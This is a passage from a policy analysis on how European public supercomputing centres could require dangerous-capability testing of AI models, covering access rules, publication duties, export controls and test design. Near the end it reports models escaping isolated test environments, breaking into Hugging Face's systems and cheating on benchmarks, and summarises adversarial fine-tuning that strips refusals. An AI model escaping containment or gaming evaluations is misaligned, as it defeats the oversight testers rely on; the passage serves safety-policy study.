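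Two independent experts then score the proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of implementation. A proposal needs at least 3 on each criterion and 10 in total. EuroHPC describes the current track as focusing on "ethical" AI, but ethics is not one of the criteria. Reviewers might lower a project's impact score because it had no safety plan, but the project could still pass with 3 for impact and 3.5 on each of the other criteria. A careful safety plan would hardly help a team, because EuroHPC gives time to passing proposals in the order they arrived and does not rank them. Safety would need its own minimum score to reliably affect which projects get time.

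Research projects that already have EU funding pass without further evaluation and get priority, according to EuroHPC's 2025 access policy slides. European consortia that build open language models often have EU grants, so a safety question put only to the expert reviewers would miss some of the most relevant projects. These consortia have usually been through an ethics review for their grants, but that review may come years before there is a model to test.

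A successful applicant accepts the award on EuroHPC's online platform, which prompts the host to set up access. This is a good time to make a testing condition binding, because the team has not yet used any computing time and EuroHPC can still withhold it. The larger awards also go to EuroHPC's governing board for approval. The board approved the eighth round of Extreme Scale projects in November 2026, according to the list of decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, and could ask about testing before approving the next one.

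The team's members then open accounts with the host. LUMI's general terms of use, last changed in February (LUMI, 2026), require the principal investigator to ensure that each member's identity has been checked. LUMI can also ask the principal investigator for a progress report at any time. A centre could use these reports to find out whether a training run has grown beyond its plan or whether the team has added a dataset that the reviewers never saw.

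LUMI also takes away part of a project's remaining time if the project has not used enough by the halfway mark, so a team that saved GPU-hours for tests at the end could lose them. A centre that required testing would have to exempt those hours from the cut or grant them separately.

When an allocation ends on Vega, a EuroHPC machine in Slovenia, the team has at most one month to copy its data elsewhere and cannot run jobs during that time, according to *EuroHPC access*, the user guide from the machine's host, IZUM. Testing a large model takes GPUs, so the team would have to finish its tests before the allocation ends or find another machine.

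The last step is a final report on the project's results and its use of the machine, due within three months after access ends. If a team does not submit it, EuroHPC may refuse future proposals from every member of the research group. This is a serious penalty for academics who depend on public machines, and EuroHPC could also attach it to a testing condition. But the report itself comes too late to serve as a checkpoint. A team that met the deadline of 27 February 2026 would have lost access around the end of September and owed its report by the end of December. The 2024 procedure did not require teams to notify EuroHPC before releasing a model, so the weights could have been online for months before the report arrived.

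### What the rules cover

In addition to going through the application process, users must agree to the centre's own terms. Most centres wrote these terms with simulations in mind, and the terms deal more with accounts and acknowledgements than with what a finished model can do.

| Machine or track | Permitted use | Publication | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's AI tracks | Mainly civilian research; no military use of results (2024 call) | Open science and a final report | Focus on "ethical" AI, including foundation models |
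| LUMI | The purpose granted, with good research practice | Results public unless otherwise agreed or specified | No specific rule |
| Jean Zay | The objectives in the application | Results must lead to publication | A specialist committee reviews AI proposals |
| Alps | The explicit purposes in the application | Publications must credit CSCS | Separate policies for machine learning projects |
| Isambard-AI | Research in line with the machine's stated purposes; no commercial use | Users must disseminate useful results | AI safety research is a stated purpose |

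There is no requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities in EuroHPC's AI for Science call, its 2024 call details, LUMI's general terms, GENCI's rules on eligibility and project leaders' duties, or the grant terms for Isambard-AI. CSCS's rules on the purpose of accounts do not cover testing either. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on its AI Factories, the AI-focused centres it is building around its supercomputers, users generally commit to crediting the machine in their papers, contributing to events and submitting a report.

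All the centres in the table tie computing time to an approved purpose. CSCS's *User Regulations* allow people to use an account only for the purposes stated in the project application. CSC, which hosts LUMI, can take the purpose from a research plan, a proposal or a contract. CEA, which runs TGCC, another French centre, also bans "illegal or immoral purposes", and "immoral" is so vague that it might cover almost anything.

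A team breaks a purpose rule if it requests time to study proteins and trains a chatbot instead, but not if it trains exactly the model it described and releases it untested. A centre could narrow this gap under its existing terms by approving only plans that include testing, which would make testing part of the approved purpose. But it would be hard to argue that a team misused its computing time by skipping a test after the computing was over.

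The existing rule closest to a testing condition concerns military use. Applicants to EuroHPC's 2024 call promised not to use their project's results for military purposes. Because the promise covers results as well as computing time, it continues after the allocation ends, and a rule about releasing weights would have to do the same. Its weakness is that it binds only the applicant, so an army could still download any model weights the applicant publishes.

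EuroHPC's civilian focus comes from its 2021 founding regulation (available on EUR-Lex). That focus may be loosening, since member states added "security-use needs" to the list of needs that European systems should serve in *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026).

Most of the rules on ethics are general. LUMI's users commit to good research practice, and the terms link to a European code of conduct for research integrity. The grant terms for Isambard-AI go a little further. According to the University of Bristol, the university and UKRI acknowledge there that running AI supercomputers raises ethical and legal challenges and may be subject to new regulation. The clause does not require any testing, but it would make it hard for either of them to call a new safety rule unexpected.

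France has the most developed review of AI projects. GENCI's access rules, dated May 2023, divide proposals among eleven thematic committees, one of which handles AI. A committee of their chairs proposes how to share out the computing time, and a second committee, led by GENCI's chief executive, makes the final decision. Before opening an account, a centre can also ask the research ministry's security and defence office for an opinion on the user. That opinion covers only the person, but a centre could ask the same office about a model.

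The centre's director can approve projects that request up to 50,000 GPU-hours, measured on the V100, an Nvidia processor from 2017. Only larger requests go through the full review. For AI projects, the leader can be a doctoral student or a master's student on a laboratory placement. At a third of the V100's peak speed, 50,000 hours comes to about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, more than four times what was used for GenSLMs. A student could therefore get enough computing time for a sizeable genome model through the route with the least scrutiny.

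The first NAIRR call, in 2024, invited projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and Isambard-AI's stated purposes include AI safety research. These choices help researchers who want to study safety, but they impose no requirements on teams training models for other purposes.

### When a duty to publish meets a failed test

Public centres usually want results to be available to everyone because taxpayers have paid for the machine, and in many cases they grant free time on condition that users publish. GENCI's 2023 rules require work done with its computing time to lead to publication, whether the user is a university or a company. GENCI (2025) still described access on those terms last year. EuroHPC JU, in *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, likewise offers free access to organisations of any kind, provided that they do open science.

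An outside tester might find that a model trained on one of these machines under a testing condition gives real help with a biological weapon. The team would then have to keep the weights private under that condition, but the centre's publication rule may seem to require the team to publish its results. A team that wants to release the model anyway could use the publication rule as an excuse.

How serious this conflict is depends on what counts as a result. When a physicist runs a simulation, the result is normally a paper, and most of the publication rules make sense if "result" means that. GENCI asks project leaders to list their publications with DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals give to articles. LUMI prefers peer-reviewed results, and reviewers read papers. According to the University of Stuttgart's *EuroHPC* guide, teams with Regular or Extreme Scale awards must publish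 in the scientific literature and present their work at conferences. A team could do all of this without releasing any weights, by describing how it built and tested the model and why it withheld it.

That reading is less convincing for a project whose sole purpose was to produce an open model. If the approved proposal promised open weights, the weights are the result, and a paper about them would be a poor substitute. The competition that gave Tilde its GPU-hours avoided this problem, perhaps by accident, because a winner with a dangerous model could have published only its findings.

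Publishing a paper can also release too much. The Apertus team released its data and code as well as its weights, which open science encourages. For a model that took 6 million GPU-hours, withholding the weights still helps, because few people could afford to repeat the training. But training GenSLMs, a genome model, would take only about 1,500 GPU-hours at the speed Apertus reached on Alps, which anyone could rent for a few thousand dollars. If such a model failed a test, the team would also have to withhold its dataset, and perhaps its code, because they would be nearly as useful to an attacker as the weights.

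### What "unless otherwise agreed" could do

LUMI's publication rule requires results to be public "unless otherwise agreed or specified", for example in a contract for commercial use. CSC's *Terms of use* for its other research services contain a similar exception. The commercial contract is only an example, so the existing terms would let CSC and a user agree in writing to withhold a model that fails a safety test.

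This would remove the excuse for releasing a dangerous model, but it would not oblige anyone to withhold it. The wording only allows CSC and the user to make an agreement, which they should do before training starts. If they wait until a test has gone badly, the team will have spent months on the model and may have promised it to partners, and CSC will be negotiating with people who already have a copy of the weights.

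CSC can waive the publication duty in LUMI's terms because it acts for the consortium of countries that share the machine. But a project that got its time from EuroHPC has a separate duty to EuroHPC, which CSC cannot waive.

EuroHPC's open science duty looks flexible enough to let users withhold a model that fails a test. The 2021 regulation requires most users to take an open science approach to sharing the knowledge they gain, in line with Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Under Horizon Europe's rules, research data should be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Model weights are not obviously research data, but the same principle would suit them well. EuroHPC's governing board can set more detailed open science rules, and could specify that a failed test makes it necessary to keep a model closed.

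The regulation already exempts small and medium-sized companies from open science when they work on their own innovations. Similarly, companies that use Fugaku in Japan can pay to keep their results confidential. Other exceptions protect the public. Users of LRZ, a supercomputing centre near Munich, promise not to break export control rules when they share or publish certain results. These centres evidently do not treat publication as an absolute duty, and it would be odd to let users withhold results to protect trade secrets but not to withhold a finding that a model helps people make weapons.

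Jean Zay would need a new rule to exempt a team from publishing, because GENCI's publication duty has no exception like LUMI's, and industrial users must also do open research. GENCI could probably accept a paper in place of the weights under its current rules, but a team with a dangerous genome model would have more trouble, because a useful paper might reveal too much.

Isambard-AI's terms are looser. UKRI and the University of Bristol must make "every reasonable effort" to ensure that users commit to sharing their useful results with the public and others who could benefit. A team could reasonably argue that publishing a model that helps people build weapons does not serve that aim, but it could just as well argue that a powerful model is useful to thousands of honest researchers. A written exception for such models would be safer.

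A short exception could work. It would let the team withhold the weights, and anything that would let others rebuild them cheaply, if a named tester advises against publication. The team would still have to publish a description of the model and state that it failed. Other researchers would then know what had happened, and the public would get some return on its money.

Teams might use such an exception to keep valuable work to themselves. A university that plans to start a company around its model has a reason to prefer secrecy, and calling a model too dangerous to release also makes the work look impressive. Companies already have ways to keep results private, some of which they must pay for, and a safety exception should not become a free alternative. The outside tester should therefore decide whether the exception applies. The exception should also lapse after a fixed period unless the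 tester renews it, because a model that gives unusual help today may no longer do so once better ones are freely available.

### How quickly centres could change their terms

Centres have given themselves wide powers to change their rules. CSC can change LUMI's terms with two weeks' notice, and anyone who keeps using the machine after that has accepted the new terms. CINECA, which hosts Leonardo in Italy, can make "any reasonable change" to its access policy at any time, and users who object may stop using its machines (CINECA, 2024).

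Everyone who opens an account on LUMI accepts the same general terms, whoever granted the time, so a testing clause in those terms would cover both EuroHPC's share of the time and the national shares. The clause would not apply on Leonardo or MareNostrum 5, where EuroHPC would have to write the condition into its own calls for proposals or persuade each host to adopt it.

EuroHPC or a national funder could also require LUMI's users to test their models. Under LUMI's terms, funding authorities may set additional conditions, such as limiting use to research. NAISS, Sweden's national supercomputing organisation, has almost the same wording in its terms. The examples in both documents concern who may use the machine and whether the work is research, so testing would be a new kind of condition, but the host would only need to pass it on to users.

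Changing the terms in the middle of a project would work badly, even where the terms allow it. If CSC announced a testing rule when a team had one month of training left, the team could try to finish within the two weeks' notice, copy its latest checkpoint and leave. It would not have accepted the rule, because it would have stopped using LUMI before the rule took effect. A team with three months left could not do this, so the rule would fall hardest on the projects furthest from having anything to release. The change would also be unfair to people who had planned their budget and staff around the old terms. Finnish law governs LUMI's terms, and Finnish courts can adjust contract terms that they find unreasonable. CINECA's policy itself requires changes to be reasonable.

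New terms are much easier to defend when they apply only to new projects. EuroHPC's 2024 call required applicants to use the latest version of the project document for each deadline, and the office rejected proposals on outdated forms. EuroHPC could therefore ask every applicant a new question about testing at the next deadline, about two months later. GENCI holds two large rounds a year and grants time for one year. If it changed its rules just before a round, the last large projects under the old rules would have about six months left to run.

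Centres can also limit a new rule to AI projects, as CSCS is already set up to do. According to CSCS, its individual platforms can have policies that override the general ones, and its Machine Learning Platform has separate rules on project types, budgets and duration. CSCS could add testing there without affecting the climate scientists who use the same machine. Its users may also be used to some inspection. In an older version of CSCS's *Code of Conduct*, users who ran their own code agreed to show it to the centre's analysts if necessary, to improve its performance. Opening a model to safety testers would be a bigger step.

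GENCI may get a similar opportunity. In an October 2024 talk, *Actualités GENCI (IA/Quantique/HPC) France et Europe*, GENCI's head of operations, Proux (2024), reported that Jean Zay was hosting more than 1,200 AI projects a year and that strategic allocations for creating large AI models were under consideration. Until then, GENCI's rules had referred teams to EuroHPC if they needed more than about 500,000 GPU-hours, roughly half of what BLOOM used. If France creates a separate route for large models, a testing condition on that route would leave nearly all of the 1,200 projects unaffected. It would also miss a student with a genome model and 50,000 GPU-hours, so GENCI would still need to ask about training data on the ordinary application form.

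## Export control as a check that centres already run

When CSC revised LUMI's terms in February 2026, LUMI told users that the main change concerned their responsibility to obey the law, including export controls and sanctions. Export controls restrict where sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge may go. Many cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses and include supercomputers. Public centres therefore already police some of what people do with their machines and with the results. Centres would have to do more under a testing condition, but much of the paperwork would be familiar.

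### What users already promise

Under LUMI's export annex, a compulsory part of the general terms, the hardware and computing services count as dual-use items. Results and the expertise people gain from them can count too. Anyone who uses LUMI, applies for time, creates a project or adds a member to one affirms that neither the use nor the results will break export rules or sanctions. Users also promise not to transfer software, results, research data or skills to restricted countries. The principal investigator must make sure nobody on the team is on a sanctions list.

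As LUMI's host, CSC is responsible for inspection and monitoring, and users and allocators must notify it of illegal research. If CSC has reason to suspect that someone is using LUMI in breach of export restrictions or sanctions, it must report this to the export control unit of the Finnish foreign ministry. If it suspects a crime, it must also notify the police.

LUMI's terms let CSC treat continued use as acceptance, but CSC required active approval for this change. Every user had to approve the new terms by 12 April 2026 or lose access, and people with two separate accounts had to approve them twice. The annex is dated 10 February, so CSC needed about two months to put new obligations on every user of a machine that serves much of Europe. CSC's *Export restrictions and sanctions* (2025) had already introduced almost the same text for its Finnish research services in June 2025, which gave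 it less to prepare. Users only had to log in and agree, whereas a testing condition would take teams longer to meet because they would have to find a tester and set aside GPU-hours.

Sweden's NAISS adopted similar rules on 27 May 2026, which mention AI by name. Users may not transfer AI models or model weights to countries, organisations or other entities under export restrictions or sanctions. NAISS warns that using cloud services and shared repositories may count as such a transfer. It may screen users, their affiliations and whole projects, and it can suspend access without notice. If it suspects a breach, it may alert the Swedish export control agency, the police or the security service.

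German centres rely on declarations. In LRZ's *Compliance with German Export-Control Regulations*, users declare that they have read the EU's dual-use regulation and its annexes, which run to hundreds of pages. They promise to follow the law when they share or publish results that could be used for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for missiles to carry them. They also agree to report relevant changes in their projects without delay. A centre with a testing condition would want the same agreement to report changes, so that it hears about new training data.

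### Why centres run these checks

The reasons NAISS gives are sanctions, EU and Swedish law on dual-use technology, and supplier contracts that pass on American restrictions. The EU's Regulation 2021/821 applies in every member state, and its first annex lists the controlled items. National law adds enforcement, and CSC's duty to report comes from a Finnish act that took effect in September 2024. CSC has also strengthened its network monitoring to block access from sanctioned countries and started a network in which universities and research organisations can share good practice on export control.

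The American restrictions reach European users through contracts. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built LUMI with AMD processors, and both are US companies. US suppliers put export restrictions into their contracts with CSC, which passes them on to everyone who uses the machine. A doctoral student in Helsinki may therefore have to follow US Commerce Department rules without dealing with an American company.

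A funder's testing requirement could reach the student by the same route. But an American supplier has a strong reason to insist on its export-control clause, because the US government can penalise the supplier. A centre that ignored the clause might also struggle to buy its next machine. A funder would have to apply comparable pressure, most obviously by withholding money or computing time.

The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has recently asked more of data centres. Its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to companies based in Macau, or in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Supplying advanced chips for that purpose now requires a licence, and data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers. According to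 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November and applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. About 760 Nvidia H100 processors would reach that level, fewer than a fifth of the number that trained Apertus.

Few academic centres have customers of this kind, so the rule will probably change little for them. It is still a useful precedent because it makes operators responsible for knowing who is using a large amount of computing power. But an operator can comply without learning anything about the model the customer trains.

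### From recipients to capabilities

Export control officials mostly ask who will receive something and what the recipient will do with it, while people testing for dangerous capabilities ask what a model can do in anyone's hands. A team of Finnish researchers with no foreign partners could answer every question about sanctions honestly without knowing whether their model could help someone make a weapon. None of the four documents (LUMI's annex, CSC's earlier version, NAISS's rules and LRZ's declaration) requires models to be tested for dangerous capabilities.

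*Export Control*, guidance from GWDG, the computing centre in Göttingen, comes closest to a suitable check for large AI models. The principal investigator must classify every project, old or new, as civil, dual-use or military. A project is dual-use if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that other people could directly misuse to cause significant harm, for example to life, health or the environment. A dangerous AI model would fit that description well, even if its developers had only peaceful aims.

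However, the answer affects access only if a team member comes from a country under embargo. GWDG will not admit that person to a dual-use project without consent from BAFA, the German export control office. A German team that declared that its genome model could be seriously misused, for example, would get the same access as a team studying rainfall.

GWDG could require testing for any project classified as "dual-use". The question is already on the form, and this rule would cover small biological projects that fall below a compute threshold. But principal investigators classify their own projects, usually before there is a model to examine, and a team that wanted to avoid tests could choose "civil". Somebody with relevant expertise would have to check at least some of the answers.

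Self-declaration is a weakness of export control too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that authorities have trouble detecting transfers of software and technology because nothing physical crosses a border. They may need specialised audits with digital forensics to prove a violation, and some researchers do not realise that they are exporters. CSC can block connections from a sanctioned country because an internet address shows roughly where a user is, but network monitoring cannot show whether a model could explain how to make a toxin. The existing checks therefore suggest that centres can collect promises, screen people and refer suspicious cases, but they provide little evidence about whether a centre could judge a test result.

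The state also enforces export control. NAISS warns users that serious breaches can lead to several years in prison, and CSC can contact a ministry whose officials handle such cases. A centre that added a testing condition to its terms could impose only its own penalties, unless a public body agreed in advance to receive bad test results and act on them.

The US government has at least once imposed export controls on AI models because of what they could do. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts press reports that a US company had warned officials about a way round the safeguards that would give users access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws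 and writing code to exploit them.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

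The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown thinks the department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised for years that using software remotely is not an export, and an Anthropic customer sued to have the order set aside. For a public centre, though, the bigger difference is that Anthropic could still withdraw its models when the letter arrived, while a university could not withdraw weights it had already published.

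### Whether published weights escape

Open weights mostly escape export control on both sides of the Atlantic. The EU's controls on technology do not apply to information "in the public domain" or to basic scientific research. The European Union's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) states this for nuclear technology, for example. inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* (2026), a guide from a French open-source consultancy, describes a similar exception for software. Here "public domain" means that anyone can get the material and pass it on freely, whatever its copyright status.

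In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified technology and software from the export regulations once they are publicly available without restrictions on further distribution. The US government's first attempt to control model weights directly, the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), followed the same approach. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models, "consistent with its general practice".

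The threshold was 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. That is about 15 times the training compute of Apertus, so no large academic model would have come near it. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the rule gave developers abroad a perverse incentive to publish advanced models trained on American chips, because publishing a model would free it from the controls. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, removing the export category for model weights as well.

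Export law relaxes once something is public, because restricting it then achieves little, but a testing condition would have to take effect before publication.

Unpublished weights are a harder case, and a finished model's weights remain unpublished while testers examine it. Export law would probably still not cover a general chatbot. SIPRI explains that technology is controlled only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance, and that software is usually controlled only if it was specially designed or modified for such an item. A model that researchers had trained to design listed viruses might count as specially designed, but one that writes emails and translates Romansh does not.

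If an unpublished model did fall under the controls, putting it online could itself be an export. Dutch officials took that view of a scientific paper in 2012, when they made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before publishing experiments in which bird flu had become transmissible between ferrets. A district court agreed with them in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the licence.

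Article 4 of the EU dual-use regulation also lets a national authority require a licence for an item that is not on the control list, by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a tester found that an academic model gave real help with such weapons, the authority could try to use this power before the weights were released. It is unclear whether that would work, because a team that publishes a model openly has no particular recipient or use in mind.

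A clause that lets a tester block release could cause a different problem for American teams. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) exempts the results of fundamental research if the researchers intend to publish them. However, results do not count as intended for publication while the researchers accept restrictions on publishing them, and the clause looks like such a restriction. The effect would usually be small, since few academic models would be controlled anyway, but a US centre should get legal advice before writing the clause.

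Governments could narrow the exemption for published material. Under the current US regulations, as published online in the eCFR, some encryption software and certain files for making guns remain controlled even after someone has posted them online. A machine can use the gun files directly to make something dangerous, much as a computer can run a set of model weights. China's 2024 dual-use regulations have no exception for published material, according to inno3.

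In the US, a broad licensing requirement for open weights might conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech, which US courts extended to encryption source code around 2000. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building safeguards for speech into any licensing scheme.

Read literally, NAISS's rules are stricter than the law. They state no exception for published weights, which people in a sanctioned country may be able to download from a public repository. NAISS probably did not mean to ban open-weight releases, because it tells users to ask their own institution's lawyers whether sharing results falls under dual-use restrictions. Still, a Swedish team with cautious lawyers might hesitate to release a finished model.

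LRZ's declaration is the only one of these documents that explicitly covers publishing results. But in it, users promise only to obey export law, which does not restrict most published weights. If LRZ wanted to check models before release, it would need to add a promise that does not depend on export law, such as one to keep a large model's weights private until a named tester has reported on them.

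## How a testing requirement would work

A testing condition would mainly require a team to promise to keep its model's weights private until a tester has reported on them. The centre would also have to decide which projects must make that promise, who should test the models, what the tester should do, and what should happen after a bad report.

### Choosing the trigger

The easiest trigger to apply is the size of the allocation. Alps and Isambard-AI both use Nvidia's GH200 processor. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, one GPU-hour comes to:

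10^15 × 3,600 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

A centre can divide any compute threshold by this number to get a threshold in GPU-hours.

| Threshold (FLOP) | GPU-hours at 40% of peak | GPU-hours at the speed Apertus reached | Compared with British awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 7,000 | 9,000 | Within the 20,000-hour limit of the Rapid Access route |
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 90,000 | Just above the 50,000-hour minimum of the 2026 open access call |
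| 10^24 | 700,000 | 900,000 | Half or more of the largest award in that call |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 9 million | At least five times the largest award |

A centre should set its limit at the lower GPU-hour figure, because otherwise an efficient team could cross the FLOP threshold without reaching the limit. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the GH200's peak speed roughly doubles with 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers now use for part of their training.

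Counting the compute behind a project's starting weights would bring very small projects under the rule. A student who spends an afternoon adapting the larger Apertus model would need a full set of tests, because the project's total would exceed 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A second, lower threshold for new training would solve most of this problem. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would exempt the student but still cover Apertus 1.5 and the Finnish team that continued training BLOOM.

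For biology models, the testing requirement should be triggered by subject rather than size, because a worrying genome model can be tiny. The application form could ask whether the training data includes genetic sequences from viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, the sequences Evo 2's developers left out. Asking about all biological sequence data would be simpler, but it would also cover people who study crop genes or industrial enzymes. Either question works only if teams answer honestly and report any data they add later.

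A project's subject is a poor guide to whether its model will be able to hack. In October 2026, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, released a much stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during development. The company traced this to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A university team building a coding assistant could truthfully answer "no" to a question about cyberattacks and still end up with a model that can exploit software flaws.

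The centre needs to know what the model can do, but nobody can measure that when the team applies. A tester could run a short set of questions on checkpoints during training and order full tests if the scores get close to those of the best downloadable models. The last check has to come after the final stage of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, meaning the later stages that shape a model's skills and behaviour. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro that had kept all its security-related training data solved 90.5 per cent, as Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). A tester who had checked only K3 would have badly underestimated that version. Moonshot gave no figure for the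 extra compute, so it's hard to say whether a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for new training would catch a similar jump in a smaller model.

The three triggers work best in sequence. Teams would take a short screening test if their compute or subject triggered it, and their score would then determine whether they need the full test. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would be reasonable for the first step because screening takes few resources, though teams could still split their work to stay below it.

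### Testing weights that anyone can alter

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main ways to test for misuse: automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they reproduce little of the back-and-forth between a real attacker and a model.

A model that refuses to answer can spoil any of these tests. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, while Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Refusals give a closed model some protection, but the US government's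 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted that people who run GLM-5.2 themselves can bypass its safeguards.

OpenAI went further before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, who could retrain a published model but not build a comparable one from scratch. The researchers then did the retraining themselves.

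The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it did about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then made one version as good as they could at biology and another at hacking.

The biology version learned to search the web and trained on questions and procedures that specialists had helped collect. Early experiments showed the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. The hacking version practised on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. It had a terminal, security tools and a web browser, and the team blocked sites that published the answers.

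Retraining greatly improved the model's biology scores, partly because the model had stopped refusing. Even so, the retrained model beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four biology tests, by one point, and it remained worse than human experts at finding faults in protocols. On four other tests, run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

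The hacking version hardly improved. Its gains on professional-level challenges were within the margin of error, and it could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed for mundane reasons, such as mishandling its tools, managing its time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them.

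These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to what was already available, because the team did not retrain the rival open models or give them the same tools. But the team's training sets were small and its tools simple, so a determined attacker might have achieved more with gpt-oss. The tests also used a near-final checkpoint. A centre should require tests of the exact weights that the team plans to publish, including any intermediate checkpoints.

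An outside evaluation in July 2026 was quicker and narrower. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One benchmark had 41 tasks about flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The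 best US models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

So a week was enough to get a useful answer to one question. The assessment did not cover biology, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which hacking tests the institutes could run. The institutes also could not retrain the model, as OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss, because the weights had not yet been released. A public centre would be in a better position because it has the weights on its own storage before release.

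K3's results show why a testing condition has to name the test. Moonshot's in-house benchmark also requires the model to run its own code on the target, and K3 succeeded a third of the time. But on that benchmark the model receives the source code and a short hint, and the targets include different software. Without a named test, a clause that forbids releasing any model that "can exploit software flaws" would mean very little.

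CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists what an evaluator should specify, including the harmful outcome, the person attempting it, the resources that person already has, the obstacle the model removes and the obstacles that remain. Without these details, a centre can't tell which attackers a passing result applies to.

Genome models are harder to test than chatbots. King and colleagues filtered thousands of candidates by computer, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 designs to get 16 working viruses. The same experiment with viruses that infect humans would be dangerous, so a tester would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how well the model predicts viral sequences it has never seen. A centre would probably reduce the risk from genome models more by controlling their training data than by testing the trained models.

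A model being tested for hacking ability might break into outside systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. They took information that helped them cheat on the test. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. A supercomputer that holds other people's research is a bad place for such tests unless the host can completely isolate part of it from the rest.

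### What the tests would cost

The computing is cheap if the tester doesn't retrain the model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They also ran the simulated company network ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, one of these network runs cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model.

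A model the size of the larger Apertus would process at most about 1.9 billion tokens in all these tests. That would take 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Even if the processors ran at a tenth of their peak speed, the tests would take around 700 GPU-hours, compared with 6 million for training. This estimate leaves out some extra computation for long texts, but the total would still be tiny compared with training.

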